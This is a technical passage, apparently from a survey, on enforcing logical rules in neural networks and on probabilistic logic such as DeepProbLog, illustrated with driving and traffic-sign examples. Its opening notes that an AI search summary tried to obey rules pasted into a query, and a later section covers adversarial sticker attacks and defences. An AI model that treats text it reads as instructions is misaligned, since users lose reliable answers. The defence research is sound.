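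*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) argues that models can also follow the made-up grammatical rules of invented languages, which they can't have memorised, and supports this with searches of the web and eight collections of training text. In one check, the researchers pasted three of their rules into Google. Models have no fixed boundary between instructions and other text, and for two of the rules, the AI-generated summary seemed to try to follow the rule instead of describing search results.

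### When a prompt is enough

Changing the prompt is a sensible remedy when the model already has the relevant knowledge, nothing else in the prompt works against the added instruction, and an occasional mistake is acceptable. Advice about errands meets these conditions. Stating the missing fact is the most direct fix, but someone has to know which fact is missing, and a user who thinks to write that the car must be at the car wash doesn't need to ask the question. An instruction to check feasibility works without anyone knowing the missing fact in advance, so it suits a general chatbot better, provided that its developers also test it on requests with no hidden problem.

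A program should enforce any rule that must hold every time. If a system follows a rule in 98% of cases and its lapses are independent, it has a 13% chance of making 100 decisions without breaking the rule. The risk is greater when the rule contradicts ordinary usage or when the system must apply it many times in a row. Thimmaiah and colleagues got their correct answers by running the programs in interpreters, which apply swapped rules as reliably as ordinary ones. A program can likewise block a prescription above the maximum dose, whatever the model's prompt contains.

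## Imposing rules on a network's training and outputs

A prompt changes only what a network reads. Developers who train the network can also add a rule to the loss, and developers who control its output can have a program reject or replace any answer that breaks the rule. For example, a network that monitors a car's camera and microphone might have to follow the traffic rule "if an ambulance has its siren on, give way." It might give a probability of 0.9 that an ambulance has its siren on, but only 0.3 that the car should give way.

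### A penalty for breaking the rule

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, proposed a way to measure how badly such outputs fit a rule. Their semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy it:

L = −ln Σₓ Πᵢ P(xᵢ)

The sum runs over every combination x of true and false outputs that satisfies the rule. P(xᵢ) is the network's probability for output i if that output is true in x, and 1 minus that probability if it is false. Multiplying these probabilities treats the outputs as independent.

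Of the four combinations, only an ambulance with no giving way breaks the ambulance rule. Its probability is 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The outputs therefore satisfy the rule with probability 1 − 0.63 = 0.37, and the loss is −ln 0.37, or about 0.99.

Training can lower this loss by changing either output. Raising "give way" to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.09, but lowering "ambulance" to 0.1 reduces it slightly further, to 0.07, because 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.93. A network can therefore satisfy the rule by giving its premise a low value.

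The current outputs determine which of the two probabilities changes more during training. If a is the probability of an ambulance and g the probability of giving way, the push to lower a is proportional to 1 − g and the push to raise g is proportional to a. In the example, 1 − g is 0.7 and a is 0.9, so the push to raise g is stronger. If a were only 0.6, the push to lower a would be stronger.

Labelled examples help to prevent this. If the recording is labelled as containing an ambulance, lowering that output from 0.9 to 0.1 raises the ordinary loss from 0.11 to 2.30. This increase outweighs the 0.92 reduction in the rule's loss unless the developers give the rule a weight above about 2.4. An unlabelled recording has no ordinary loss to offset that reduction.

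Yet Xu and colleagues got some of their best results with unlabelled data. They trained a network to read handwritten digits with only 100 labelled images and many unlabelled ones, using the rule that each image shows exactly one digit. Accuracy rose from 78.5% to 98.4%. Most of this gain probably came from pushing the network towards confident predictions, since an older method that does this without a logical rule reached 96.3%. When every image had a label, the rule made no real difference.

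The rule mattered more when the outputs depended on each other in complicated ways. In another experiment, a network had to find the shortest route between two points on a small grid by deciding separately whether each link belonged to the route. Without the rule that the links must form a path, only 7% of its answers were paths. With semantic loss, 70% were, and the share of exactly correct routes rose from 5.6% to 28.5%. Accuracy on individual links fell from 85.9% to 83.1%, because the network now left out some likely links to form a connected route.

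### Degrees of truth

Other systems use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that treats a network's outputs as degrees of truth between 0 and 1 and combines them with arithmetic. In the version the paper recommends, "a and b" becomes ab, "a or b" becomes a + b − ab, and "if a then b" becomes 1 − a + ab. Training then adjusts the network to make the rules as true as possible.

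For the ambulance rule this gives 1 − 0.9 + 0.27 = 0.37, the same number as before. The two methods can differ when a statement appears more than once in a rule. "There is an ambulance or there isn't" has a probability of 1 whatever the network's output. With the fuzzy formulas and an output of 0.5, its truth is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75, so training would push the network to change its output to satisfy a statement that can't be false. The fuzzy result can also depend on how the rule is written. Xu and colleagues tried two fuzzy versions of "exactly one digit". One always came out as fully true and the other almost always did, so the network could learn nothing from either.

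Fuzzy logic also offers several formulas for "if", and they train a network differently. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, worked out how strongly each one pushes on the two sides of a rule. Applied to the ambulance example, with a at 0.9 and g at 0.3, their formulas give these values:

| Operator | Truth of "if a then g" | Value | Push to raise "give way" | Push to lower "ambulance" |
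|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 1 − a + ag | 0.37 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 − a + g, but at most 1 | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Gödel | 1 if a ≤ g, otherwise g | 0.30 | 1 | 0 |
| Goguen | 1 if a ≤ g, otherwise g/a | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.37 |

The Gödel operator has the advantage that it never trains the network to deny the ambulance. But it pushes the network towards giving way just as hard on an ordinary street, where a might be 0.1 and g might be 0, although there is almost certainly no ambulance. The Goguen operator pushes ten times as hard in that case. Van Krieken and colleagues expect both to work poorly.

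They also argue that denying the premise is often the right correction. If a network reports a raven that isn't black, it has more likely mistaken something else for a raven than got the colour wrong, because most things that aren't black aren't ravens. By the same argument, a doubtful ambulance on a road with little emergency traffic is probably a van. However, missing a real ambulance is much worse than giving way to a van, and none of these formulas reflects that difference. In their experiments, the largest improvements came from combinations of operators that don't satisfy the usual laws of logic.

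Logic Tensor Networks can prevent denial of the premise by letting a developer restrict a rule to selected cases, such as recordings that people have labelled as containing an ambulance with its siren on. The selection doesn't depend on the network's output, so training can't satisfy the rule by changing whether the network detects an ambulance. However, someone has to label the recordings.

The developer also has to choose how to combine a rule's truth over many recordings. Badreddine and colleagues use

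truth of "for all" = 1 − (average of (1 − truth)ᵖ)^(1/p)

If the rule has truth values of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 in three recordings, the combined value is 0.67 with p = 1 and 0.53 with p = 2, and it approaches the lowest value, 0.2, as p grows. A low p can average out a rare but serious violation, while a high p makes training sensitive to a single mislabelled recording. A newer version, *sLTN* (2026), still has a setting for each logical operator and for each way of combining truth values.

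### Traffic rules on real footage

*ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence on driving. It adds 243 rules to a set of 22 videos, each about eight minutes long and recorded from a car. People had already drawn a box around each road user or traffic light in the videos and described it using labels from a set of 41. Most of the rules forbid two labels from applying together, such as red and green on the same traffic light. Others require, for instance, that anything crossing the road be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Together, the rules reduce the possible combinations of labels from about 2 trillion to 5 million.

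Giunchiglia and colleagues then trained six detectors on the videos without using the rules. Over 90% of the detectors' predictions broke at least one rule, whatever confidence threshold the researchers set for counting a label. All six sometimes labelled a signal red and green at once. More accurate detectors did not necessarily break fewer rules.

The 90% figure probably overstates the problem, because many of the violations may be missing labels rather than contradictions like the red and green light. One rule requires every box to have a road user or traffic light in it, and another requires every road user to have a location. A box with no labels breaks exactly those two rules, and the average prediction broke about two.

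Giunchiglia and colleagues added the rules to the loss, using three kinds of fuzzy logic. This often improved accuracy but never significantly reduced violations. They also used a solver to correct the predictions afterwards, which took at most a few thousandths of a second per prediction. One version changed as few labels as possible. Another set a higher penalty for changing labels that the detector usually gets right. If a signal is labelled both red and green, removing either label counts the same in the first version, but the second removes the less reliable one.

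The table shows the results for their best detector. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how well the detector finds and labels objects.

| Use of the rules | Score | Obeys every rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8 | No |
| Penalty in training (Łukasiewicz) | 31.8 | No |
| Correction that changes the fewest labels | 30.6 | Yes |
| Correction weighted by reliability | 30.8 | Yes |
| Penalty and weighted correction | 31.8 | Yes |

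Correcting as few labels as possible slightly lowered the score of all six detectors, while the weighted correction never lowered it. Adding the rules to the loss had less predictable effects. With Gödel operators, the score of the detector in the table fell to 29.6, and on a stricter measure another detector fell from 16.6 to 15.7. The improvements are also somewhat overstated, because the published scores are the best that each method achieved over several settings.

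A company that needs its detector to obey the rules can add a correction step without retraining the detector. The gain in accuracy is too small to be a reason for doing so. A detector that scores 31.8 out of 100 still makes many mistakes, though after correction none of them break the rules.

### Layers that exclude forbidden combinations

Instead of correcting an answer afterwards, developers can build the rule into the network's last layer. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, do this with the formula

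p(y | x) = q(y | x) × c(x, y) / Z(x)

Here x is the input, y is a combination of outputs, and q is the probability the network would give y without the rule. The factor c is 1 if y obeys the rule and 0 if it doesn't. Z is the total probability of the combinations that obey the rule, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1 again.

In the ambulance example, the layer sets the forbidden combination to zero and divides the other three by 0.37:

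| Ambulance | Give way | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| Yes | No | 0.63 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| No | No | 0.07 | 0.19 |

The most probable answer is now to give way to the ambulance. But if the network had initially given the ambulance a probability of 0.6, the most probable permitted answer would have been that there is no ambulance and no need to give way, with a probability of 0.48. The layer guarantees that the two outputs agree, but it can do this by overriding a correct detection.

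Ahmed and colleagues tested their layer on maps from the computer game Warcraft II, where a network has to mark the easiest route across a grid of 12 by 12 squares. An ordinary network produced a connected route for 57% of the maps. Semantic loss raised this to 61%, and the layer raised it to 100%. The route exactly matched the correct one on 55% of maps with the ordinary network, 59% with semantic loss and 78% with the layer. Accuracy on individual squares fell slightly with the layer, from 97.7% to 96.3%, because a valid route that goes a different way gets many squares wrong.

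*MultiplexNet* handles rules about quantities as well as yes-or-no labels. Hoernle, Karampatsis and colleagues (2021), who describe it in *MultiplexNet*, first rewrite a rule as a list of permitted cases and give the network a separate output branch for each. Suppose a number must be at least 2 or at most −2. If the network's raw output is r, the branches are

g(r) + 2 and −g(−r) − 2

where g is a function that never gives a negative result, such as ln(1 + eʳ). A raw output of 0.5, which breaks the rule, becomes 2.97 in one branch and −2.47 in the other. During training the network learns which branch suits the data. Whichever one it picks, the output obeys the rule. This works well for something like a speed limit on a robot arm, but a complicated rule can have far too many cases. Ahmed and colleagues estimate that their route-finding rule would need trillions.

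Their own layer also scales poorly to large problems, because it has to calculate Z. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) avoids this calculation with a layer that goes through the outputs in an order the designer chooses. For each output, the layer takes the highest-scoring value that the rules and the earlier choices permit. Beforehand, a program works out which extra rules the early outputs must obey so that later ones always have a permitted value left.

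The order in which the layer processes the labels can determine whether its output includes the ambulance. If it starts with "ambulance", it accepts that label because the score is 0.9, and the rule then requires it to accept "give way" too. If it starts with "give way", it rejects that label because the score is 0.3, and the rule then requires it to reject "ambulance". Both outputs obey the rule, so the guarantee holds in either order.

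Konathala and colleagues ran a version of the Warcraft test on the original grid and on a 30-by-30 grid. They also separated the effect of using the layer in training from that of using it on the final output.

| Use of the layer | Valid routes, 12 × 12 | Cheapest route, 12 × 12 | Valid routes, 30 × 30 | Cheapest route, 30 × 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5% | 59.7% | 6.4% | 5.1% |
| In training only | 60.5% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 5.7% |
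| On the output only | 100% | 78.3% | 100% | 11.5% |
| Both | 100% | 78.7% | 100% | 12.1% |

Nearly all the benefit came from enforcing the rule on the output, and training with the layer added almost nothing. This agrees with ROAD-R, where only the correction step stopped the violations. A developer can also add the layer to a network that somebody else has trained. On the larger grid, every route was valid, but only about one in eight was optimal. The rule defines what counts as a route but doesn't specify which terrain is harder to cross.

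Other exact methods ran out of time on the larger grid. The layer by Ahmed and colleagues ran out of time even on the smaller grid, where it had succeeded in their own experiments, so the comparison depends partly on the limit of five seconds per training example. Konathala and colleagues left out systems in which the network estimates only the cost of each square and an ordinary program finds the route, because they say these solve a different version of the task, though that design would be the obvious choice for anyone who needs a route. CASPER's preparation step can also become very slow when many outputs depend on each other.

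### Checking text as a model writes it

A program can impose rules on a language model's output in a similar way while the model generates text. Before the model adds each piece of text, the program checks which pieces could still lead to a permitted result and removes the others. The model then chooses from what is left. Developers often use this method to make sure that the output follows a fixed format or the grammar of a programming language.

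Grammar checks catch only some errors. An instruction to divide the phrase "fifty metres" by two can be grammatical in a programming language but makes no sense, because a phrase isn't a number. *ChopChop* (2025) extends the checks to what a program means. At each step, as a language model writes a program, the method builds a description of all the programs that could follow from the text so far and tests whether any of them satisfies the constraint. The paper tests this on two tasks, one requiring programs to combine only compatible kinds of data and the other requiring them to be equivalent to a given program. The model met the constraints more often than with no checks or with grammar checks alone, and the method added little computation.

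Checking a model's output against rules doesn't establish whether the output is true. For example, a model might write a driving plan that first describes the road and then gives an action. If a rule forbids continuing when an ambulance is approaching, the checker will remove "continue" after the model writes "ambulance approaching". But if the model writes "road clear", the checker will allow "continue" even with an ambulance right behind the car, because it checks the action only against the model's own description.

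### Shields for agents that act

A shield is a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions. In 2018 Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues developed shields for agents that learn by trial and error. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from or replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Because the shield can work during training as well as afterwards, the agent doesn't have to cause an accident to learn to avoid one. A penalty in the agent's reward can only discourage accidents, and often does so only after a few have happened.

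A shield has to look ahead, since an action can be harmless now and still make an accident unavoidable. Take a car that travels at 10 metres per second and can slow down by 5 metres per second every second. It needs

10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres

to stop. Suppose it is 25 metres from a stationary ambulance and makes a decision once a second. Carrying on for one second leaves 15 metres, which is enough, so the shield allows it. Carrying on for another second would leave 5 metres. The shield blocks this and makes the car brake, although the car would not have hit anything during that second.

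The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the numbers used to calculate it. On a wet road where the brakes are half as effective, the car needs 20 metres to stop, so the shield would have let it get too close. The shield also depends on the car detecting the ambulance and measuring how far away it is. Marra and colleagues point out that a shield which allows for such uncertainty may be able to offer only a probability of safety, and that looking further ahead can make the computation much harder.

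An output layer that covers both perception and action can satisfy the ambulance rule by changing the perception to "no ambulance" instead of changing the action. A shield avoids this weakness because it changes only the action. Developers can get the same effect from an output layer by locking in the perception before they apply the rule.

### Rules that are wrong or too strict

Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly strict rules may make a system perform worse, though they give no measurements. If a rule is false in 2% of cases and a layer always enforces it, the system will be wrong in at least those 2%, however good the network is. A training penalty for breaking the rule does less harm, because the network can still break it when the evidence against it is strong.

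Giunchiglia and colleagues kept only rules that held for every labelled box in their videos. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because people don't always do so. A detector that had to obey this rule could never report a pedestrian crossing elsewhere, which is when a driver most needs to know. They also dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, which is true, because some of the human labels broke it by mistake.

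Checking rules against existing data doesn't ensure that they will hold when conditions change. In the videos, everything that crossed the road was a pedestrian or a cyclist. If a deer steps out, the corrected detector must label it as a pedestrian or a cyclist, or as not crossing. The uncorrected detector could have reported that something was crossing without identifying it.

This limits what enforcement can do for common sense, which consists mostly of rules with exceptions. Even under the ambulance rule, a driver need not give way if the ambulance is on the other side of a solid barrier between the two directions of traffic. The designers can add that exception, but the network then has to recognise barriers as well, and the system can fail to give way if the network detects a barrier that isn't there.

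## Probabilistic logic over what a network perceives

Under one traffic rule, a car must give way to an ambulance unless a barrier separates them. A network may be unsure about both the ambulance and the barrier, and probabilistic logic keeps that uncertainty instead of rounding each output to yes or no. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.9 that an ambulance is coming with its siren on, and 0.3 that a barrier separates it from the car. If the two are independent, the probability that the car has to give way is 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63. The network needs no training examples that show an ambulance and a barrier together, because the rule covers the combination.

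*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) extends ProbLog, a programming language in which facts have probabilities, so that a neural network can supply those probabilities from an image. The rules stay in the program, where people can read and change them. Training adjusts the network to reduce the error in the program's final answer.

### Learning digits from their sums

Their best-known example is adding handwritten digits. The training data consists of pairs of images, each labelled only with the sum, so the network never sees which digit an image shows. The program contains the rule

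*if image A shows x and image B shows y, then the sum is x + y*

Suppose a partly trained network gives image A a probability of 0.7 of being a 3 and 0.3 of being an 8. It gives image B a probability of 0.6 of being a 5 and 0.4 of being a 0. There are four possible readings:

| Image A | Image B | Sum | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 |
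| 8 | 5 | 13 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |

Two of them add up to 8, so P(sum = 8) = 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. If the label is 8, the loss is −ln 0.54, or about 0.62.

Training lowers the loss by raising the total of 0.54. Adding 0.01 to the probability that image A is a 3 raises the total by 0.006, because a 3 must be paired with a 5, which has a probability of 0.6. Adding 0.01 to the probability that it is an 8 raises the total by only 0.004. The two probabilities must add up to 1, so training shifts probability from 8 to 3 for image A, and likewise from 0 to 5 for image B.

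Once we know that the sum is 8, the reading "3 and 5" has a probability of 0.42 / 0.54 = 0.78. Training therefore shifts the network as much as if someone had labelled image A "3" with 78% confidence and "8" with 22%. Marra and colleagues describe a 2026 method, EM-NeSy, that calculates such probabilities explicitly and then trains only the network, using them as targets. The symbolic part can then be any program that calculates the targets, even one whose slopes can't be calculated.

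The label does not show which reading is correct. If the network had given 8 and 0 the higher probability, the same label would have strengthened that mistake. Other pairs have to correct it. For example, when a 3 appears with a 1, the label is 4, which rules out reading the 3 as an 8. Some tasks lack such corrective examples, and a network trained on them can learn concepts with the wrong meanings.

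Manhaeve and colleagues compared DeepProbLog with an ordinary network that took both images at once and chose among the 19 possible sums. DeepProbLog scored higher and needed only a few thousand training steps, while the ordinary network learned much more slowly. A better-designed network, which processed each image separately with the same layers, improved on the first but still learned more slowly and was less accurate than DeepProbLog. The comparison measures the benefit of knowing addition in advance, which the ordinary networks had to learn from the examples. Chiatti and colleagues cite DeepProbLog as evidence that added knowledge can greatly reduce how much data a system needs.

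Training can also set probabilities in the program itself. In another experiment, a player tosses a coin, draws a ball from each of two urns, and wins if the balls match or if the coin lands heads and at least one ball is red. From 256 games labelled only as won or lost, DeepProbLog learned to recognise heads and tails, to name the colours, and to estimate the coin's bias and the mixture of balls in each urn. It then classified all 64 test games correctly.

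### The cost of adding up every possibility

The calculation that gave 0.54 is called weighted model counting. The program considers every possible situation, keeps those in which a statement is true, and adds up their probabilities:

P(statement) = Σ P(situation), over all situations in which the statement is true

Semantic loss uses the same sum to measure how well a network's outputs fit a rule. But according to *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024), it works with a fixed set of yes-or-no statements, while DeepProbLog's rules can contain variables. One DeepProbLog rule for addition therefore covers every pair of images.

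Manhaeve and colleagues explain the method with a burglar alarm. There is a burglary with probability 0.1 and an earthquake with probability 0.2, and either sets off the alarm. Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5 and calls if she does. Three uncertain facts make eight situations, and Mary calls in three of them. The program doesn't have to list them, because it can rearrange the sum as

0.5 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.14

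The three facts are independent, but conclusions drawn from them can depend on each other. A neighbour, John, hears the alarm with probability 0.4 and, like Mary, calls if he hears it. If John calls, the alarm must have gone off, so the probability that Mary calls rises from 0.14 to 0.5. Marra and colleagues make this point to counter the common belief that such systems can only handle unrelated concepts.

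With n yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ possible situations. Images of two three-digit numbers have a million possible readings. No known method avoids this growth in the worst case, because exact weighted model counting is #P-hard, where #P is the class of problems about counting solutions. If every fact has a probability of ½, the weighted count is the number of situations in which the statement is true, divided by 2ⁿ. A fast method for weighted counting could therefore count the solutions to any logical formula, which no known method does quickly in every case. Even finding out whether a formula has any solution can be very hard.

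Many practical problems are much easier than the worst case. People add three-digit numbers one column at a time, carrying a 1 when needed, and a program can count the possible cases in the same way. Each column has 100 possible pairs of digits and two possible carries, so the program considers 600 cases for three columns instead of a million. A street scene with 40 uncertain facts has about a trillion possible situations, but the amount of computation depends on how the rules connect those facts as well as on how many there are.

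Researchers have developed several ways to reduce the cost, each with a drawback.

- A circuit stores the rearranged sum, like the one for the burglar alarm, as a set of additions and multiplications. DeepProbLog uses this method. Evaluating a circuit takes time proportional to its size, but the circuit can grow exponentially with the formula and become too large to build. Marra and colleagues note that KLay, a 2025 method, runs circuits faster on graphics processors but does not remove this problem.
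- Sampling tries some situations at random and gives up exactness. The estimates can also be very noisy early in training. If an untrained network considers all digits equally likely, at most one in 1,000 random readings of two three-digit numbers gives the labelled sum. A method called EXAL reduces the waste by sampling explanations of the label and weighting them.
- *A-NeSI* (2022) trains one neural network to estimate the weighted count and another to find the most probable explanation. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024), a thesis that includes this work, reports that it handles far larger problems than exact methods without losing accuracy. It was tested on only a few kinds of problem, and its estimates come without a general guarantee. The developers also have to assume in advance what sort of probabilities the perception network will produce.
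- DPNL, a method from *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025), fixes one symbol at a time and uses a program called an oracle to check whether the answer is already settled. If the labelled sum is 8 and image A is a 9, no value of image B can be right, so the search skips all ten. The result is exact, but the running time is hard to predict. If the oracle can seldom settle the answer early, the search still has to go through most of the combinations. The same paper shows how to use an oracle with DeepProbLog programs.

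A search can also stop early and report a range for the probability. In the digit example, suppose it has examined both readings in which image A is a 3. It has found a probability of 0.42 for readings that sum to 8 and 0.28 for readings that don't, and 0.30 remains unexamined. The true probability of a sum of 8 must lie between 0.42 and 0.72. A range may be enough if the system only has to decide whether a risk exceeds 10%.

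Marra and colleagues reject the claim that no hybrid system can scale. They cite a protein-design system whose approximate training method can handle several thousand interacting amino acids at once. The system still uses a solver to produce its designs.

### Problems larger than those in training

Manhaeve and colleagues also trained DeepProbLog on one-digit numbers and tested it on three-digit ones. The program needed only a small change to combine the digits into numbers before adding them. Accuracy was somewhat lower than for single digits because there were more digits to misread. A network that reads 98% of digits correctly will read all six digits in two three-digit numbers correctly about 89% of the time. The ordinary network could not generalize to longer numbers.

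In another test, the program contained bubble sort, a procedure that repeatedly compares neighbouring numbers in a list. The network only had to learn when to swap two numbers. The table compares DeepProbLog with differentiable Forth, an earlier system that also uses neural networks to fill gaps in a program.

| Length of training lists | Differentiable Forth, accuracy on lists of 64 | DeepProbLog, accuracy on lists of 64 | DeepProbLog, training time |
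|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 11 seconds |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 14 seconds |
| 4 | 20.7% | 100% | 32 seconds |
| 5 | Not reported | 100% | 114 seconds |
| 6 | Not reported | 100% | 245 seconds |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because bubble sort will correctly sort a list of any length if the network makes the right choice for every pair of numbers. Training time also grows quickly as the lists get longer, even when they are still very short. On arithmetic word problems, where the networks had to choose the order of three numbers and the operations to apply, DeepProbLog scored 96% to 97% and differentiable Forth 96%.

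Neural Logic Machines, which Honghua Dong and colleagues introduced in 2019, have the harder task of learning the content of their rules from examples, though their layers are already arranged like logical rules. Marra and colleagues report that these networks also generalised from small problems to larger ones in sorting and in reasoning about graphs. The results on longer sums and taller Towers of Hanoi mentioned earlier come from a 2023 study by Anji Liu and colleagues, who trained the neural and symbolic parts together.

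These tests change the size of the problem but not how each digit or number looks. Being able to add doesn't help a network read a smudged digit unless it is also given the sum. Marra and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that research still needs to test when explicit structure makes systems more robust, and how much this depends on whether the rules hold in the new setting.

### Recognising a stop sign with stickers on it

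Knowledge can help a system identify an obscured road sign, the equivalent of the smudged digit, if the system has more than one way to recognise an object. Suppose an attacker puts stickers on a stop sign, and the main classifier gives only a 0.2 probability that it is a stop sign, or odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. A separate detector finds an octagon, and the system has the rule "if it is an octagon, it is a stop sign" with a weight of 3.

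A weight of 3 means that a situation in which the rule holds counts e³, or about 20, times as much as one that breaks it. Since the detector has found an octagon, the rule holds only if the object is a stop sign. The odds become

0.25 × e³ ≈ 5.0

and the probability rises to 5.0 / 6.0, or about 0.83. Unlike the layers that exclude forbidden combinations, a weighted rule can lose to strong evidence. If the classifier had given a probability of 0.01, the result would have been only 0.17.

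Gürel, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks*, tested a system of this kind on 12 types of German traffic sign. They gave each type two rules. One specifies a feature that is enough to identify the sign, such as an octagon for a stop sign. The other specifies a feature the sign must have, so the lack of an octagonal border counts against "stop". Besides the main classifier, the system uses 18 models that detect borders, arrows, digits and other features.

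Unlike the classifier, these models receive an image that an older image-processing program has reduced to the sign's border or to the outline of the symbols inside it. Stickers in the middle of the sign are therefore less likely to affect the model for the sign's shape.

Learning the weights was difficult because the main classifier was almost perfect on clean images, so training gave it nearly all the influence. Gürel and colleagues solved this by randomly flipping its output in some training examples. They tried different proportions of flipped examples and reported the best results for each type of attack. In practice, a defender would have to choose the proportion without knowing what attack was coming.

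The test of the sticker attack used 40 images of stop signs with stickers added digitally. The ordinary classifier recognised two of them, and adding the rules raised this to 35. Another classifier, trained to resist this kind of attack using images with small patches designed to mislead it, recognised 36 without the rules and all 40 with them.

The rules had a clearer advantage against other attacks. The classifier trained on patches scored 11.3% against images distorted in a way that resembles heavy JPEG compression, and 61.8% with the rules. The rules also helped with image changes that weren't attacks. They raised the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 57.6% to 72.4% on images with altered contrast, from 85.5% to 89.6% with altered brightness, and from 76.2% to 78.1% in artificial fog.

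### When the attacker also fools the octagon detector

If the octagon detector misses the doctored sign, the rule about octagons holds whether or not the object is a stop sign, so it no longer raises the probability, which stays at 0.2. The opposite rule, "if it is a stop sign, it is an octagon", counts against the correct answer. With a weight of 3, it divides the odds by 20, and the probability falls to about 0.01.

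Each rule adds information but can also give an attacker something new to target, so an attacker may not need to fool the classifier. Suppose the classifier correctly gives a probability of 0.9 that a sign is a stop sign, so the odds are 9. If the attacker hides the octagon from the other detector, the second rule reduces the odds to 0.45 and the probability to 0.31, and the system misses a sign that the classifier alone would have recognized. An attacker could also put an octagonal frame around a different sign to make the system report a stop sign.

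Gürel and colleagues' main results come from attacks on the classifier alone, with full access to its weights. They did not attack the whole system this way because parts of it prevent the usual calculation of how each pixel affects the result. Instead, they trained another network to imitate the whole system's answers, altered images to fool the imitation, and tested those images on the real system.

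The table shows some of the results. The second column gives the largest change the attack could make to a pixel's brightness, on a scale of 0 to 255. "Attack-trained" refers to a classifier trained on images altered by up to 16 units.

| Classifier | Largest change | Attack on the classifier: without rules | With rules | Attack designed on an imitation: without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
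| Ordinary | 8 | 43.1% | 71.8% | 60.5% | 76.2% |
| Ordinary | 32 | 3.6% | 26.1% | 24.3% | 37.5% |
| Attack-trained | 8 | 71.9% | 85.6% | 81.5% | 86.4% |
| Attack-trained | 32 | 19.6% | 32.6% | 70.1% | 68.4% |

The rules helped less when the attack took the whole system into account, and in the last row they slightly reduced accuracy. But the attack on an imitation was weaker overall, since changes that fool one network do not always fool another. Even the classifiers without rules did better against it. The results therefore do not show how well the system would withstand an attacker who had full access to every detector. Gürel and colleagues point out that many earlier defences failed when researchers designed attacks specifically for them.

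They also proved that rules can help even when the individual detectors are fairly weak. In a simplified case, the main classifier is always wrong on attacked images, and there are n detectors for each of the two kinds of rule. The system's accuracy is then at least

1 − e^(−2n(α − ε)²)

where α is how often a detector gives its evidence when it should and ε is how often it does so when it shouldn't. If α is 0.8 and ε is 0.3, the formula guarantees an accuracy of only 39% with one detector of each kind, but 99% with ten.

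The proof assumes that, for any given sign, the detectors make their mistakes independently. This may not hold when a large sticker hides both the border and the lettering, or when thick fog obscures the whole sign. If ten detectors all fail on the same images, they are no better than one. The number of rules therefore matters less than whether the detectors rely on different evidence.

### Guarantees against small changes

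Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change to the input up to a certain size will alter the answer, whereas tests can only show that particular attacks failed. *Improving Certified Robustness via Statistical Learning with Logical Reasoning* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) extended this guarantee from single networks to systems that combine several detectors with weighted rules.

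They begin with a known method that adds random noise to an image many times and averages the detector's outputs. If the average is g, the noise has standard deviation σ and the attacker's change has size C, the average cannot fall below

Φ(Φ⁻¹(g) − C/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With g = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, a change of size 0.25 can reduce the average to no less than 0.78, and one of size 0.5 to no less than 0.61. For a change of size 1, the formula guarantees only 0.24, so the answer could change from yes to no.

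Yang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of rules with a stop-sign detector whose probability could fall as low as 0.3 under attack, which is too low to guarantee the answer. The probabilities from two other detectors, one for octagons and one for the word "STOP", can't fall below 0.9. Adding the rules that a stop sign is an octagon and that anything with "STOP" on it is a stop sign raises the guaranteed probability of a stop sign from 0.3 to 0.7.

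Giving both rules a weight of 3 and working through the eight combinations of true and false gives a similar result, about 0.73. The rules help only if the octagon and text detectors are reliable. If those detectors' probabilities could also fall to 0.3, the guarantee for the stop sign would drop to about 0.17, lower than without any rules.

Checking such a guarantee exactly is also #P-hard. Yang and colleagues proved this by showing that a program that checks robustness could be used to do the weighted counting described above. They therefore developed a way to calculate bounds for systems whose weighted counts are manageable. On five image and text datasets, they report significantly stronger guarantees than the best methods without rules. *CARE* (2022) replaces the exact reasoning with a neural approximation to handle larger image datasets and the detection of malicious PDF files. It also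 reports significantly stronger guarantees than earlier methods.

These guarantees do not cover rules that don't suit the situation. If a lorry is carrying a stop sign to a building site, the classifier, the octagon detector and the text detector can all be right, and the rules will make the system more confident that it has found a stop sign. But whether the car behind should stop depends on where the sign is and why it is there, so someone would have to add a rule about that and a detector for signs being transported.

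## Right answers from wrong concepts

DeepProbLog can learn to read digits from their sums alone because other pairs of images usually correct a wrong reading. With some rules, nothing corrects it. Take a car that learns from street scenes labelled only "stop" or "go", using the rule

*stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road, and otherwise go*

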